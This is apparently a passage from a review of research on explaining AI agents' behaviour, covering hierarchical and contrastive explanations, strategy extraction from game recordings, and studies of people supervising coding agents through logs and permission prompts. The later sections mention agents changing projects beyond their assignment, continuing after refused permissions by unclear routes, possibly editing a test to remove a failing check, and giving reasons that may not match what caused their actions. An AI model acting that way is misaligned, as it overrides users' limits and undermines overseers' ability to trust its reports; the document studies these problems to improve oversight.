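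As the researchers point out, however, keystrokes are a weak comparison. They are the same for every player, so a list of them gives no information about how well this agent plays.

A capability also describes what the agent *can* do, which may not be what it *will* do. If Link could either fight Ganon or fetch the key from where he is standing, a viewer who knows both capabilities still doesn't know which he will choose. In the StarCraft-like game, "it can found a second base if it has enough minerals" would be correct even while the agent is pulling everything back to defend. Capabilities rule out some predictions, which helps someone who wants to know an agent's limits, but they don't include the switching rule.

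Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, went further towards what an agent will do. They studied teams of robots that rescue victims and fight fires. Each robot follows its own policy and sees only its immediate surroundings. The robots share no clock, so their records may not reveal which of two tasks came first. Boggess and colleagues summarise a run in three steps:

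1. They take each robot's completed tasks in order and create a point in a diagram for every new task. If another robot has already contributed to a task, they add the second robot to the existing point.
2. They draw an arrow from each task to the next one that the same robot completed.
3. They remove any arrow that a longer path already implies.

Suppose one robot clears a corridor, another puts out a fire, and then both help lift a beam. The diagram shows that clearing the corridor and putting out the fire both came before lifting the beam, but not which of the two came first. It also shows that the robots cooperated on the beam, which would not be obvious from a separate account of each robot.

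Twenty people tried the summaries. They saw a table of which robots did which tasks, a list of rules about order, and the three most common plans from 100 runs, with their frequencies. For comparison, they also used flowcharts, one per robot. They answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to, and whether one task always had to precede another. They got 4.25 of 6 questions right with the summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts. Yet they rated the summaries higher only for completeness, and not for understanding, satisfaction or any of the other four qualities. Here too, most of the benefit did not show up in the ratings.

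The most common plan is helpful only if the robots follow it often. In a larger version of the rescue task, with nine robots and seven tasks, each of the 100 runs produced a different diagram, so a user who learned one diagram would know a plan that the robots followed only once.

Boggess and colleagues handle this variation with a second kind of explanation, which answers questions such as "when do robots 2 and 4 do this task?" They compare many runs and find the smallest set of conditions that separates the cases in which the robots completed the task from the others. They describe a condition as something that *must* happen if it clearly came before the task, and as something that *may* need to happen if the order is unclear from the runs. The same approach works for "why don't they do it now?" and "what do they do afterwards?"

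In a study of these answers, 21 people predicted the robots' behaviour. For "why not" questions, for example, they saw a map on which a task had failed and an explanation, then applied what they had learned to a second map. They did much better with the new explanations than with a version that merged separate explanations for each robot and had no "may" conditions. The difference was significant for all three kinds of question and ranged from 2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations. Participants also rated the new explanations higher on all seven qualities and took no longer to answer.

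This is close to a prediction test for subtasks, and the result is encouraging. But both versions described the robots in terms of tasks, so the study doesn't compare levels of explanation. The merged version could also omit conditions involving several robots or include irrelevant conditions, so some of the improvement came from correcting a faulty explanation. The study's rescue scenario had only four robots and four tasks. In a simulated warehouse with 19 tasks, the method produced 153 conditions for "when" questions and marked all of them "may", which would be little help to a supervisor waiting for a delivery.

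### How much of the reason to give

An agent that keeps explicit records of its goals can give its reasons, so nobody has to reconstruct them from past runs. Winikoff (2026) works with such agents in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*. Their goals form a tree, with the overall goal at the top, alternative ways of achieving it below, and single actions at the bottom.

In his main example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, for which it needs a staff card. It can get better coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is there. Or it can pay for good coffee at a shop. The agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" has six parts:

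- The agent wants kitchen coffee.
- Its own card is available.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann is not in her office.
- It prefers using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

This is a hierarchical explanation. It connects fetching the card to the subtask of getting kitchen coffee, and includes why the agent chose that subtask. It is also long for a task as simple as getting coffee.

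People often ask "why" with an alternative in mind, and a contrastive explanation covers only the difference between that alternative and what the agent did. If the user asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the algorithm drops the goals and conditions that both options share and keeps only the facts that the agent's own card was available and that the agent prefers to use it. If the user asks why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop, the explanation has to include the agent's preference for kitchen coffee. The user's choice of alternative therefore also determines the level of detail, because the explanation focuses on where the two courses of action diverge.

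In simulations with 1,000 random goal trees, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full explanation had more than ten parts. Shorter explanations aren't necessarily better, so Winikoff also surveyed people online. He analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations, and received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none.

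People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Trust in the group without explanations fell in between and didn't differ significantly from either. In two of the six situations, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people given none.

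The wording of the explanations suggests why. When the robot mixed the batter by hand, the contrastive explanation was "I did this because I do not have a mixer." The full explanation added that the robot wanted to make pancake mix and pancakes, which participants already knew. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce trust. The drone's lower score could also have a simpler cause, an apparent error in the full explanations for two situations. The drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but the explanations in the paper's appendix describe its task as guiding a first responder.

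A weakness of contrastive explanations is that the system may pick the wrong alternative. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, its contrastive explanation was only that it had a spatula. This explains why it didn't toss the pancake in the air, but not why it flipped the pancake at that moment. Participants preferred the full explanation, which included the fact that the first side was ready. They also preferred the full explanation when the drone flew towards a charging station. The contrastive one said the drone wasn't charging yet because it hadn't arrived, but left out the low battery. Both contrastive explanations were accurate but answered a question that few people would ask. Winikoff recommends letting users state the alternative themselves.

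The survey measured trust, preference and confidence, but participants made no predictions. Higher trust was appropriate because the systems behaved sensibly in every situation. If a drone had been about to abandon a delivery, an explanation that increased trust could have made things worse.

### Explanations during fast teamwork

Survey participants can reread an explanation, but someone working alongside an agent often has to absorb it while doing something else. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested this second case in Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent prepare food together in a cramped kitchen. The agent has two layers, a manager that picks one of twelve subtasks, such as putting an onion in the pot, and a worker that carries it out move by move.

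The worker acts on the manager's choice, so an announcement of that choice should accurately report the current subtask. But the manager chooses again at every time step, and a continuous display overwhelmed people in pilot tests. Fernandes and Sardinha therefore announced the subtask only when it mattered for coordination, such as when the person was in the agent's way or the agent switched subtasks, and left at least six seconds between messages. A typical message was "I want to put onion in pot".

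The 38 participants played four rounds of 80 seconds. Fourteen got no explanations, fourteen saw them as text for four seconds at a time, and ten heard the same messages as speech. Teams without explanations scored 125 on average and teams with them scored 114, a difference that wasn't significant (p = 0.136). Workload and opinions of the agent didn't differ significantly either.

The study was too small to detect a medium-sized difference in either direction, so this result isn't evidence that announcing subtasks has no effect. Fernandes and Sardinha also report that scores rose fastest with speech (11.2 points per round), then with text (8.0), and slowest without explanations (5.4). They suggest that explanations may help people adapt, although this difference wasn't significant either. If the groups finished at about the same level, as the researchers say, those who improved faster must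 have started lower. That would also happen if the messages distracted people at first and they gradually learned to handle them.

Some participants in the text group didn't notice the messages until later rounds. Others may have noticed them and been misled, since the manager sometimes switched subtasks before finishing the current one. If it has a 5% chance of switching at each step, an announcement has only a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of still holding ten steps later, and the gap between messages can delay the correction. Without knowing what makes the manager switch, the partner can't tell which announcements to rely on.

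Giving the reason as well might help. A master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation* (Zhou, 2023), tested something close to this. In the experiment, 42 people searched a simulated disaster area with a robot that sent messages through a chat window. Everyone did the task twice, once with brief messages and once with detailed ones. Paraphrases of the two versions follow.

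| Situation | Brief message | Added in the detailed message |
|---|---|---|
| The robot finds a large rock, which it can move alone | I found a large rock; let's remove it together | I could do it alone, but together we would save some seconds. If you agree, I will wait here |
| The robot finds a tree, which it can't move alone | I found a tree; come and help me remove it | I can't do it alone. If you agree, I will wait. If you don't, I will look for the next obstacle |

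Unlike the Overcooked messages, the detailed version includes a reason for the suggestion and, in the second case, a rule for what the robot will do next. Yet people's scores (p = 0.957) and reported workload (p = 0.980) were almost the same with both versions. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly either.

Zhou had expected experienced gamers to benefit from more detail and beginners from less, since other research has linked gaming skill to better attention. She cites an earlier experiment on human-machine teams in which explanations made novices more aware of the situation but made experts perform worse. In her own results, the effect of detail didn't depend significantly on gaming skill for any of the four measures, though trust came closest (p = 0.084).

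Several features of the study limit what can be concluded from this result. Zhou sorted people into beginners, intermediates and experts by how often they played video games and how well they did in a three-minute practice task. How often they played was only weakly related to their scores (a correlation of 0.2), so the groups may not have differed much in relevant skill. Both kinds of message averaged above 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for improvement. Participants could also do much of the work without the robot, and its behaviour was simple enough that someone who had seen it wait once or twice may not have needed an explanation.

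When Zhou asked which robot people preferred, half chose the one with brief messages, a third had no preference and a sixth chose the one with detailed messages. The thesis also reports that most experts, half of the intermediates and no beginners preferred more detail. This breakdown conflicts with the overall result, because it implies that 15 people preferred the detailed messages, whereas a sixth of 42 is seven. If it were reliable, it would support fitting the explanation to the user. About 12 of the 28 people who gave a reason for their preference mentioned something other than the explanations, such as one robot being smarter or faster, although Zhou had designed the two robots to differ only in their messages.

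### Why the results differ

Time pressure could explain the difference. An Overcooked player has four seconds to read a message while playing, whereas someone answering questions about rescue robots can study the explanation first. Robertson and colleagues found that short texts helped people remember a live Dota 2 match, but those people were only watching. A player has to use the information immediately, and by the time she has read that her partner is heading for the pot, she may already be in the way.

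Skill probably matters as well. In the Overcooked study, 92% of participants rated their familiarity with games at 6 out of 10 or higher. An experienced player who sees an agent carrying an onion towards a pot doesn't need a message about it. The participants in the restaurant task were novices, so the subgoal was probably new information to them. But the experiments differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of skill, and Zhou's direct test found no such effect.

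Results are mixed on whether an explanation has to include the reason for a subtask as well as its name. A reason could help because it also applies to the next decision, and people did make better predictions when Boggess and colleagues gave them conditions of this sort. However, naming only the subgoal also helped in Das and colleagues' experiment, and adding reasons made no measurable difference in Zhou's.

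These cases seem to differ in whether people needed the information to make a decision. In the restaurant task, they had to judge whether each recommendation was sound, and the subgoal gave them something to check it against. Zhou's participants mostly had to decide whether to go and help, and the brief message already contained the robot's suggestion. Knowing that cooperation would save a few seconds was unlikely to change their minds.

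The choice of measure also favoured some explanations over others. Boggess and colleagues asked people about exactly what their explanations covered. Zhou and the Overcooked researchers measured team scores, which depend on much besides how well people understand the agent. In Zhou's analysis, the best predictors of the score were how quickly people answered the robot and how well they had done during practice. Someone could learn exactly when the robot will wait and still lose points by forgetting which key lifts a victim.

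A more sensitive test in Overcooked would pause the game just before the manager switches subtasks and ask the player what the AI partner will do next. One group could hear only the current subtask, a second could also hear what would make the agent drop it, and a third could hear an uninformative message of similar length. Pausing would remove the time pressure, so a second version without pauses could show how much the explanations still help when people have to keep cooking.

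## Methods that recover strategies and subtasks from an agent's behaviour

The agent in the Overcooked experiment could announce its current subtask because its designers had given it a manager that picked one. Most learned policies output only moves, so the subtasks needed to explain them at a higher level have to come from somewhere else. Researchers have tried inferring subtasks from recordings, building extra structure into the agent, and having a language model describe a simplified copy of the policy. All three approaches produce neat descriptions, but the neatness may come from the method rather than the agent.

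### Finding strategies in recorded games

Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, developed a method that needs only recordings of an agent's behaviour. They tested it on StarCraft II battles in which the agent commands a small force and must destroy the enemy's command centre. On the way, it can capture two guarded buildings, and most types of building supply reinforcements. The most valuable is the starport, which supplies aircraft that the enemy units can't shoot down.

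The method works as follows:

1. A program translates each recording into simple facts. At every time step, it checks 51 features, such as whether the command centre has defenders and whether the agent's ground units are targeting it.
2. The program turns each game into a list of numbers, which reflect how often and how early each condition held and which actions tended to follow which. An algorithm then groups games with similar lists.
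3. For each group, the program fills in two templates. One is "when condition C holds, the agent does A for the next d steps", and the other is "the agent does A until it reaches goal G". Both allow exceptions, so the agent might need to do A only 90% of the time.
4. The program scores each filled-in template by how much better it fits the agent than it fits a player that acts at random.
5. The researchers combine the best templates into a strategy, looking especially for cases where the goal in one is the condition in another.

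Suppose a template fits a fraction p of the agent's games and a fraction q of the random player's. If p is at least q, the score is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. In the strategy game with the expanding agent, the agent might pull its soldiers back after seeing an army in 90% of games, and a random player in 10%. The score would then be about 1.76. "It gathers minerals at some point" would score zero if both players always did so. The comparison removes descriptions that fit anyone, but not those that fit any competent player, so a high score doesn't mean that a description is specific to this agent.

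For the strategy game, the method could produce "workers head east until there is a second base" and "when an enemy army is in sight, soldiers pull back for the next 50 steps". Sequeira and colleagues would classify both as tactics, though the second is a switching rule, and the one the viewer needed. The method can find this rule only if someone has included "an enemy army is in sight" among the features.

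The researchers recorded 1,000 games each from a hand-coded expert, an agent trained by reinforcement learning and a random player. The expert followed six rules in order of priority, so the researchers could compare the extracted tactics with the real ones, and the two matched well. In one group of games, for example, the expert captured the starport and then sent its aircraft against the command centre. The method correctly recovered the tactic of attacking the command centre once aircraft were present.

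Some of the other extracted tactics would mislead a user. For the same group of games, the method also looked for what the agent does until it has aircraft, and the best description it found was that the ground units do nothing. This description fitted every game in the group and only 3% of the random player's games. But the expert gets its aircraft by sending ground units to attack the starport. The description can leave out this attack and still fit because the researchers' template requires only a single idle time step just before the aircraft arrive.

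In another group, one tactic was to attack the command centre for 50 steps without a break once the agent had the stronger force. The agent had that advantage at some point in 22% of the group's games, but the sustained attack followed in only 2%. The tactic still scored well enough to appear in the results because the random player almost never did the same thing. A user who treated the tactic as a rule would usually predict the agent's behaviour wrongly.

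The trained agent was harder to describe. It destroyed the command centre in only 13% of its games, compared with 52% for the expert and 4% for the random player. Its games formed less distinct groups, with 535 of the 900 analysed games in one group and only two in another. In the largest group, its units often tried to capture a building and then wandered around the middle of the map. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that the wandering was indecision, because the method would have found a tactic if the behaviour had been purposeful. That conclusion seems premature, since the method would also have missed any purpose that didn't fit the 51 features or the two templates.

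### Condensing a team's moves

A team of agents is harder still to follow, because several sequences of moves happen at once. *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for teams of four tanks in StarCraft II. Its method feeds recordings into an episodic memory, a neural network that stores events and their order. Adjustable settings control how similar two events must be for the network to treat them as the same. The method then recalls the sequence over longer intervals, keeping the significant events and dropping repeats. Longer intervals give a coarser account, so one recording can produce explanations at several levels of detail.

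In the harder of two scenarios, the tanks had to defeat enemy units and reach a target by way of eight strategic points. Wai and colleagues say their method condensed a winning game of 254 time steps into 60 intervals, though the published summary has only 26 entries. Typical entries are "north" for steps 37 to 48 and "attack enemy 2" for steps 61 to 68.

This summary groups moves by time, which makes it much shorter than the recording, but its entries are still moves with no stated purpose. For the strategy game, it might list workers going east for 40 steps and then soldiers going west for 30. A viewer could take that in quickly, but she still wouldn't know that the workers were founding a base or that the soldiers had turned back because of an army.

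To evaluate the method, Wai and colleagues showed people games with and without explanations and asked them to rate clarity, usefulness and satisfaction. They report that overall agreement that the explanations were good was 87% in the simpler scenario and 83% in the harder one. They don't give the number of participants, and they didn't ask anyone to predict what the tanks would do.

### Agents that keep readable records

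A designer can avoid some of this reconstruction by building an agent that keeps records people can read. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng et al., 2022) describes one such agent, HEX-RL, which plays text adventures such as *Zork*. The game describes each scene in words, and the agent replies with commands such as "take egg". As it plays, the agent builds a network of facts about where it is, what is nearby, what it is carrying and what it can do with each object.

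When the agent chooses an action, HEX-RL uses an attention mechanism to give each fact a weight. It explains a single step by putting the facts with the largest weights into short sentences, such as "egg is interactable". These sentences explain little about actions whose benefits come later. In *Zork*, the agent earns no points for picking up a lamp but needs it much later to get through a dark place.

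To explain actions like this, HEX-RL looks back over hundreds of finished games and applies a series of filters:

1. It estimates how likely one step is in games that contain another. The agent always takes the egg in games where it opens the egg, so opening the egg becomes a possible reason for taking it.
2. A language model trained on records of human play removes steps that a human player would be unlikely to take in that situation.
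3. A final filter looks for steps that share an object or a location with the action, or that matter for the score.

HEX-RL produces explanations such as "the agent goes up the tree because it needs to take the egg there". In the strategy game, it might explain a worker's move at the level of the step with "there are minerals to the east", and at the level of the whole game with "it needs this move to found a second base".

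Forty people, most of them unfamiliar with the games, compared HEX-RL's step explanations with those of an agent that had no network of facts. They preferred HEX-RL's on all three questions, about confidence in the agent, human-likeness and understanding. In a separate comparison, people rated the whole-game explanations significantly higher than the step explanations for showing why the agent took a sequence of actions, given its goal. The two kinds scored about the same on the other questions, such as readability.

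HEX-RL's policy chooses one action at a time, despite the "hierarchical" in its full name, and has no layer that decides to get the egg. Only the step explanations use part of the agent's decision process, its attention weights, and a large weight on a fact doesn't prove that the agent would have acted differently without that fact. The whole-game explanations come from patterns across games, which can mislead. If the agent in the strategy game always scouts before it expands, every game with an expansion also contains scouting, whether or not the scouting made any difference.

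The filter based on human play makes explanations easier to follow by favouring steps that a person would take, but it may hide the habits that make an agent unlike a person. Peng and colleagues also found that the whole-game explanations tended to fail in games with many routes to the same end, where a user most needs to know why the agent chose one route over another.

Yan and colleagues work with goal-based (BDI) agents, which are easier to explain faithfully because they act on the goals they record. Their framework records events as the agent runs, such as gaining a belief, selecting a plan, or creating or suspending a goal. At the implementation level, it explains an event by the closest goal behind it. Mapping functions then build design-level events from the implementation-level ones. The user reads a narrative of the run at one level, picks an event and asks for its cause.

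In the strategy game, an explanation at the implementation level might be that the command to move a worker east started under the goal "found base". At the design level, it might be that the agent moved the worker because it intended to found a base, an intention it formed because it had the goal of a larger economy. The planned domain level would draw on descriptions of how people expect to use the system, and the explanation there might simply be that the agent is expanding. If an army appeared and the agent suspended the goal "found base", the log would include that change, so a user could find the exact decision point.

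The 2026 paper reports no experiment with users. Yan and colleagues suggest that the framework could also cover agents built on language models. That would take more than new mapping functions, because a goal stated in a language model's output doesn't control the model's next action the way a stored goal controls a BDI program's.

### Language models that describe a simplified policy

Language models can also describe other kinds of agents. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) first train a decision tree to imitate the agent's policy. In a decision tree, the answers to a series of questions about the situation lead to an action. To explain an action, the researchers give a language model the questions and answers that led to it, along with a description of the environment and some examples, and ask why the agent acted as it did.

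For the strategy game, the path might be "enemy army in sight: no; enough minerals for a base: yes; send a worker east". The language model could then write that the agent is sending a worker to found a base because it has enough minerals and sees no enemy army. This explanation would be hierarchical and would even hint at the switching rule. But the tree contains no subtask called "found a base", so the language model would have to infer it from the tree's questions and from what it knows about such games.

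The researchers tested this in a simulated rescue across 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They knew how the agents behaved. Some explored every room before doing anything else, some dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, and some followed a fixed route and ignored both.

For comparison, the language model also explained the same agents from a sample of their past actions instead of the path, or with no information about their past behaviour. The researchers marked by hand what each description got right. The table averages their results for the first two behaviours, and each figure is based on 120 descriptions.

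| What the language model had to identify | With the decision path | With sample actions | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy (explore first, or act at once) | 90% | 53% | 41% |
| Kind of goal (such as "an unexplored room") | 86% | 55% | 53% |
| Specific goal (such as "the rubble in room 1, 2") | 65% | 54% | 50% |
| Next action | 78% | 55% | 58% |
| Intent behind the next action | 88% | 48% | 43% |

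With the decision path, the language model made the most errors on the specific goal, which is the closest of these to a subtask. It got 42 of the 120 specific goals wrong, but only 12 of the strategies. Most of the wrong goals belonged to the exploring agents, for which the model identified the strategy 93% of the time and the specific goal only 43% of the time. A user would correctly learn that the medic was exploring, but might go to the wrong room to meet it.

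The language model also had trouble predicting what would happen after a subtask ended. When an agent that acted immediately was one step from finishing its current goal, the model identified the strategy and the goal correctly every time but predicted the next action correctly only 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues explain that the path contains only the questions behind the current decision, so it gives little information about what the agent will do after completing that goal. For the exploring agents, the model predicted the next action correctly 80% of the time in the same kind of situation.

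Average scores also don't show how much the language model relied on its own assumptions. In situations where both strategies would produce the same action, and without any information about past behaviour, the model correctly described the agents that acted at once 70% of the time, but it never got the exploring agents right. It had apparently assumed that a rescuer would deal with rubble and victims immediately, so its correct answers were poor evidence that it understood the agent. With the decision path, it was right 90% of the time for both types of agent.

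The human participants also often assumed that the agent would behave typically. Ten people could ask the language model follow-up questions, and they found this helpful mainly when the agent was exploring, because its behaviour surprised them. An explanation based on this assumption will therefore sound most convincing to people who share it.

In a larger study, 40 people judged which of two explanations was more helpful. They preferred explanations based on the decision path to those based on sample actions. When they compared path-based explanations with a human expert's, they didn't choose the expert's more often than they chose the path-based ones or called a tie. About half of the explanations based on sample actions contained something false, but this made no significant difference to people's choices. They either didn't notice the errors or didn't mind them, so such preferences can't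 show whether an explanation is faithful.

### Whether the hierarchy is really there

A decision tree only imitates the agent. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), a shorter account of the same method, acknowledges that the agent only "may" have reasoned with the tree's rules. The researchers also told the language model that if a fact is missing from the path, the agent may not consider it important. But a tree can leave out a fact the agent uses if another question happens to give the same answer.

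A basic check is to count how often a simplified description agrees with the agent. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, do this for readable rules that a program learns from recorded behaviour. In a simulated warehouse, for example, one rule was that a robot carrying nothing should move forward if a shelf due for delivery is directly ahead within one square. The researchers' activation rate for an action is

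(times the agent took the action and the rules implied it) / (times the agent took the action).

In the warehouse, the share of the robots' actions that the whole set of rules accounted for rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The rules looked sensible but left most of the robots' actions unexplained. The measure counts only the actions that the rules captured, so rules that allowed every action at every moment would score 100%. A fair test would also count how often the rules implied an action that the agent didn't take.

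Even perfect agreement with the agent's actions wouldn't show that the rules describe how it decides, because quite different rules can fit the same behaviour about equally well. Veronese and colleagues measure separately whether two sets of rules use the same conditions and whether they imply the same actions. In a driving task, the conditions kept changing late in training while the implied actions stayed more stable.

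In the strategy game, suppose that enemy armies appeared only after the sixth minute in every recorded game, and that the agent always defended from then on. "It defends when it sees an army" and "it defends after six minutes" would fit the recordings equally well. They would also do equally well on held-out games, which the method hadn't used to find its rules, if the armies arrived at the usual time. To tell the two rules apart, somebody would have to send an army at minute four, or send none at all. If the agent kept expanding until minute six with an army outside its base, the explanation about armies would be wrong.

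Researchers can also check a method by running it on an agent whose structure they already know. This can expose the method's errors, as it did with the idle ground units in StarCraft II. But a method that works on such an agent may still fail on a learned policy, which may have no subtasks to find. Sequeira and colleagues' method only considered dividing games into two to ten groups, so it would have reported at least two even for an agent that always did the same thing.

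The studies differ widely in which of these checks they report.

| Study | Prediction of behaviour | Change to the supposed trigger | Comparison with known structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequeira and colleagues | Set aside 10% of games but reported no prediction score | No | Yes, with the expert's six rules |
| Wai and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Peng and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Yan and colleagues | No | No | Not needed for the agent's goals, which the log records directly |
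| Zhang and colleagues (rescue agents) | Yes, the next action | No | Yes, with three known behaviours |
| Veronese and colleagues | Measured agreement with the agent's actions | No | No |

Wai and colleagues could probably have made such a comparison with little extra work. In their harder scenario, a separate, higher layer of neural networks guided the tanks through the eight strategic points. The researchers could have recorded that layer's choices and checked whether the breaks in their summary fell where the tanks turned towards a new point.

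Sequeira and colleagues came closest to changing the triggers, because they randomised features of the battles, such as whether a starport was present. If the agent behaved differently in battles with a starport, its presence must have caused the difference, directly or by replacing another building. But their score compares the agent with a random player, rather than comparing the agent's games with and without a starport. That second comparison would have tested several of the extracted conditions using recordings they already had. It wouldn't have worked as well for conditions that arise during play, such as having the stronger force, because the agent's earlier decisions affect them.

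### When a language model explains its own actions

The same checks apply when an agent built on a language model generates reasons for its own actions. A reason such as "I searched the archive because the user asked for older reports" may be plausible without being what led to the search. The model could produce that sentence from the request and the action alone, much as it could describe a rescuer by assuming typical behaviour. Agreement between the reason and the action is therefore weak evidence that the reason led to the action.

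A better test is to change the stated reason and keep the rest of the task the same. If the agent still searches the archive when the user asks for this week's reports, the stated reason was wrong or at least incomplete. Another test is to change something the agent didn't mention, such as the order of its tools. If it picks a different tool but gives the same kind of reason, the explanation left out something that affected its choice.

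Reasons written before an action are easier to test than reasons written afterwards. In StraTA, the agent writes a plan and then generates its actions from it, so a researcher can edit the plan and see whether the actions change. If the researcher changes "check the archive first" to "check the newest reports first" and the agent still goes to the archive, then the plan isn't a reliable guide to its next move, and a user who saw only the plan couldn't know this.

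## Studies of people following and reviewing language-model agents

Researchers can edit an agent's plan and rerun a task to test whether the plan matters, but most users never do this. They hand over a job, work on something else, and come back to a short report and a trace that may contain hundreds of steps.

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, give the hypothetical example of a researcher who asks an agent why chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to reason in steps before it answers, helps on some tests and not on others. By the next morning the agent has processed more than 120 papers and run 46 experiments. It has also narrowed six families of models down to two and adopted a scoring threshold that discards partly correct answers. The researcher could know the strategy (read the literature, form hypotheses, test them) and open any single experiment, and still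 miss these two choices, which she needs to know about to interpret the findings.

### Why a log is hard to follow

A trace normally lists an agent's steps in the order they happened. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, point out that this order is a poor guide to how the steps depend on each other. A step may use a file that the agent made much earlier, and two neighbouring steps may be unrelated. An agent may also take different steps, or the same steps in a different order, when it repeats a task.

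Their prototype turns the log into a diagram of what depends on what:

1. Every tool call becomes a point in the diagram, and so does every input and output.
2. The program draws an arrow from an output to a later tool call if the later call refers to it, for example by filename.
3. It then collects weaker evidence, such as a value that appears in one response and again in a later request. A language model proposes corrections to the diagram, and the program accepts only those that respect the order of events and the diagram's format.

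The user can still tell an exact match from a language model's guess. In one example, an agent solves a physics problem about a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The diagram shows that several calculations feed into one constant, which the agent then uses in two more. In the log, these steps are scattered among long tool responses.

This partly shows each move's purpose but leaves out the agent's reasons. In the strategy game, such a diagram would show that the second base used up the minerals, but not why the agent chose to expand instead of defending. Wu and colleagues describe usage scenarios but report no user study.

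### How practitioners decide what to allow

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex often ask for permission before they change a file or run a command. Each request concerns a single move, so the person answering has to work out what the move is for. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle these requests, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions.

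Almost half of the interviewees said they understood their agents' behaviour only partly or not at all. The survey respondents were more confident, and 73% claimed full understanding. But 63% also doubted whether agents did what they claimed to be doing, so at least 41 of the 115 respondents gave both answers. These answers are compatible, since a person can know how a tool generally works and still distrust a particular report from it.

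Interviewees felt most sure of what they could observe, such as outputs and changed files. They were less sure how an agent decided what to do or when to ask permission. One said they couldn't really tell what the subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) were doing or what instructions those helpers had. Another had approved an action, but the agent did something different from what they expected.

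Most practitioners therefore build their understanding by checking the work during or after the task. In the survey, 74% reviewed changes by hand and 67% looked at reasoning traces or logs. However, 42% sometimes stopped reading the reasoning early or skipped it because they were short of time, were tired or had too much text to read.

When a permission request arrives, they rely on rules of thumb.

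| What they consider | Survey answers |
|---|---|
| Type of action | 98% were more willing to allow read-only access, and 77% checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully |
| Scope | 81% were more willing if the access had clear limits |
| Environment | 82% were more willing if the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment |
| Fit with the task | 67% were less willing if the request didn't match the task |
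| Surprise | 64% checked unexpected requests more carefully |
| Familiarity | 57% were more willing if they trusted the tool or its maker, and 34% had become less careful over time |

The first three rules don't require predicting what the agent will do. Someone who lets it read but not delete limits the damage whatever it does next, which seems reasonable when she can't see its strategy.

Checking a request against the task does depend on her expectations, and it can fail in the same way as the viewer's guess about the worker heading east. Suppose an agent has to fix a program that fails a test, and it requests permission to edit the test file. The request fits the task whether the edit would correct a mistake in the test or remove the check that the program fails.

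Familiarity is also a weak guide. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users, and they warn that users may approve repeatedly because they are tired or facing deadlines. A system that learned from these approvals could treat the user as happy with actions she had never considered.

Refusals are also ambiguous. One interviewee turned down several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits. Refusing a move leaves the subtask in place, so the agent may look for another tactic. The researchers suggest letting users specify whether they are forbidding one action, such as reading a password file, or anything that needs the password.

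An agent can surprise people even when it stays within its permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Permissions don't determine what an agent will do, and neither do the capabilities that Verma and colleagues extracted from a game-playing agent.

Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. General rules that people wrote in advance stopped less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. People who could write their own rules mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act.

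The survey has the usual weaknesses of self-reports. The respondents were volunteers, many of whom the researchers reached through professional contacts and social media, and they chose from answers based on the interviews. Nobody compared what the respondents believed about their agents with a record of what the agents had done.

### Choices that users couldn't see

Two research groups studied users' difficulties before designing new tools. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which eight people used a simple agent in Microsoft Excel to work out the cost of restocking a food warehouse. The agent split its work into steps, and for each one it described the step in plain language, highlighted the affected cells, and waited for the user to click before going on.

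The participants liked this because it made the work easier to check, but it didn't tell them enough about the agent's choices. One noted that the agent had several options and never explained "why it chose that [specific] option". A step such as "insert a formula for monthly growth" describes what the agent is doing but not the other ways it could have done it.

Five of the eight also hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict how the correction would affect later ones. They could follow the agent's steps, but a person also needs to know how the agent will respond to a change before intervening.

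For *Atlas*, Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents ran for a few minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One described "forks in the road" where the agent could have gone five ways and picked one without telling him. Another had watched an agent drop promising hypotheses for no visible reason.

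Having a written plan didn't solve this. The plans left open which hypotheses to prioritise and how to resolve ambiguities.

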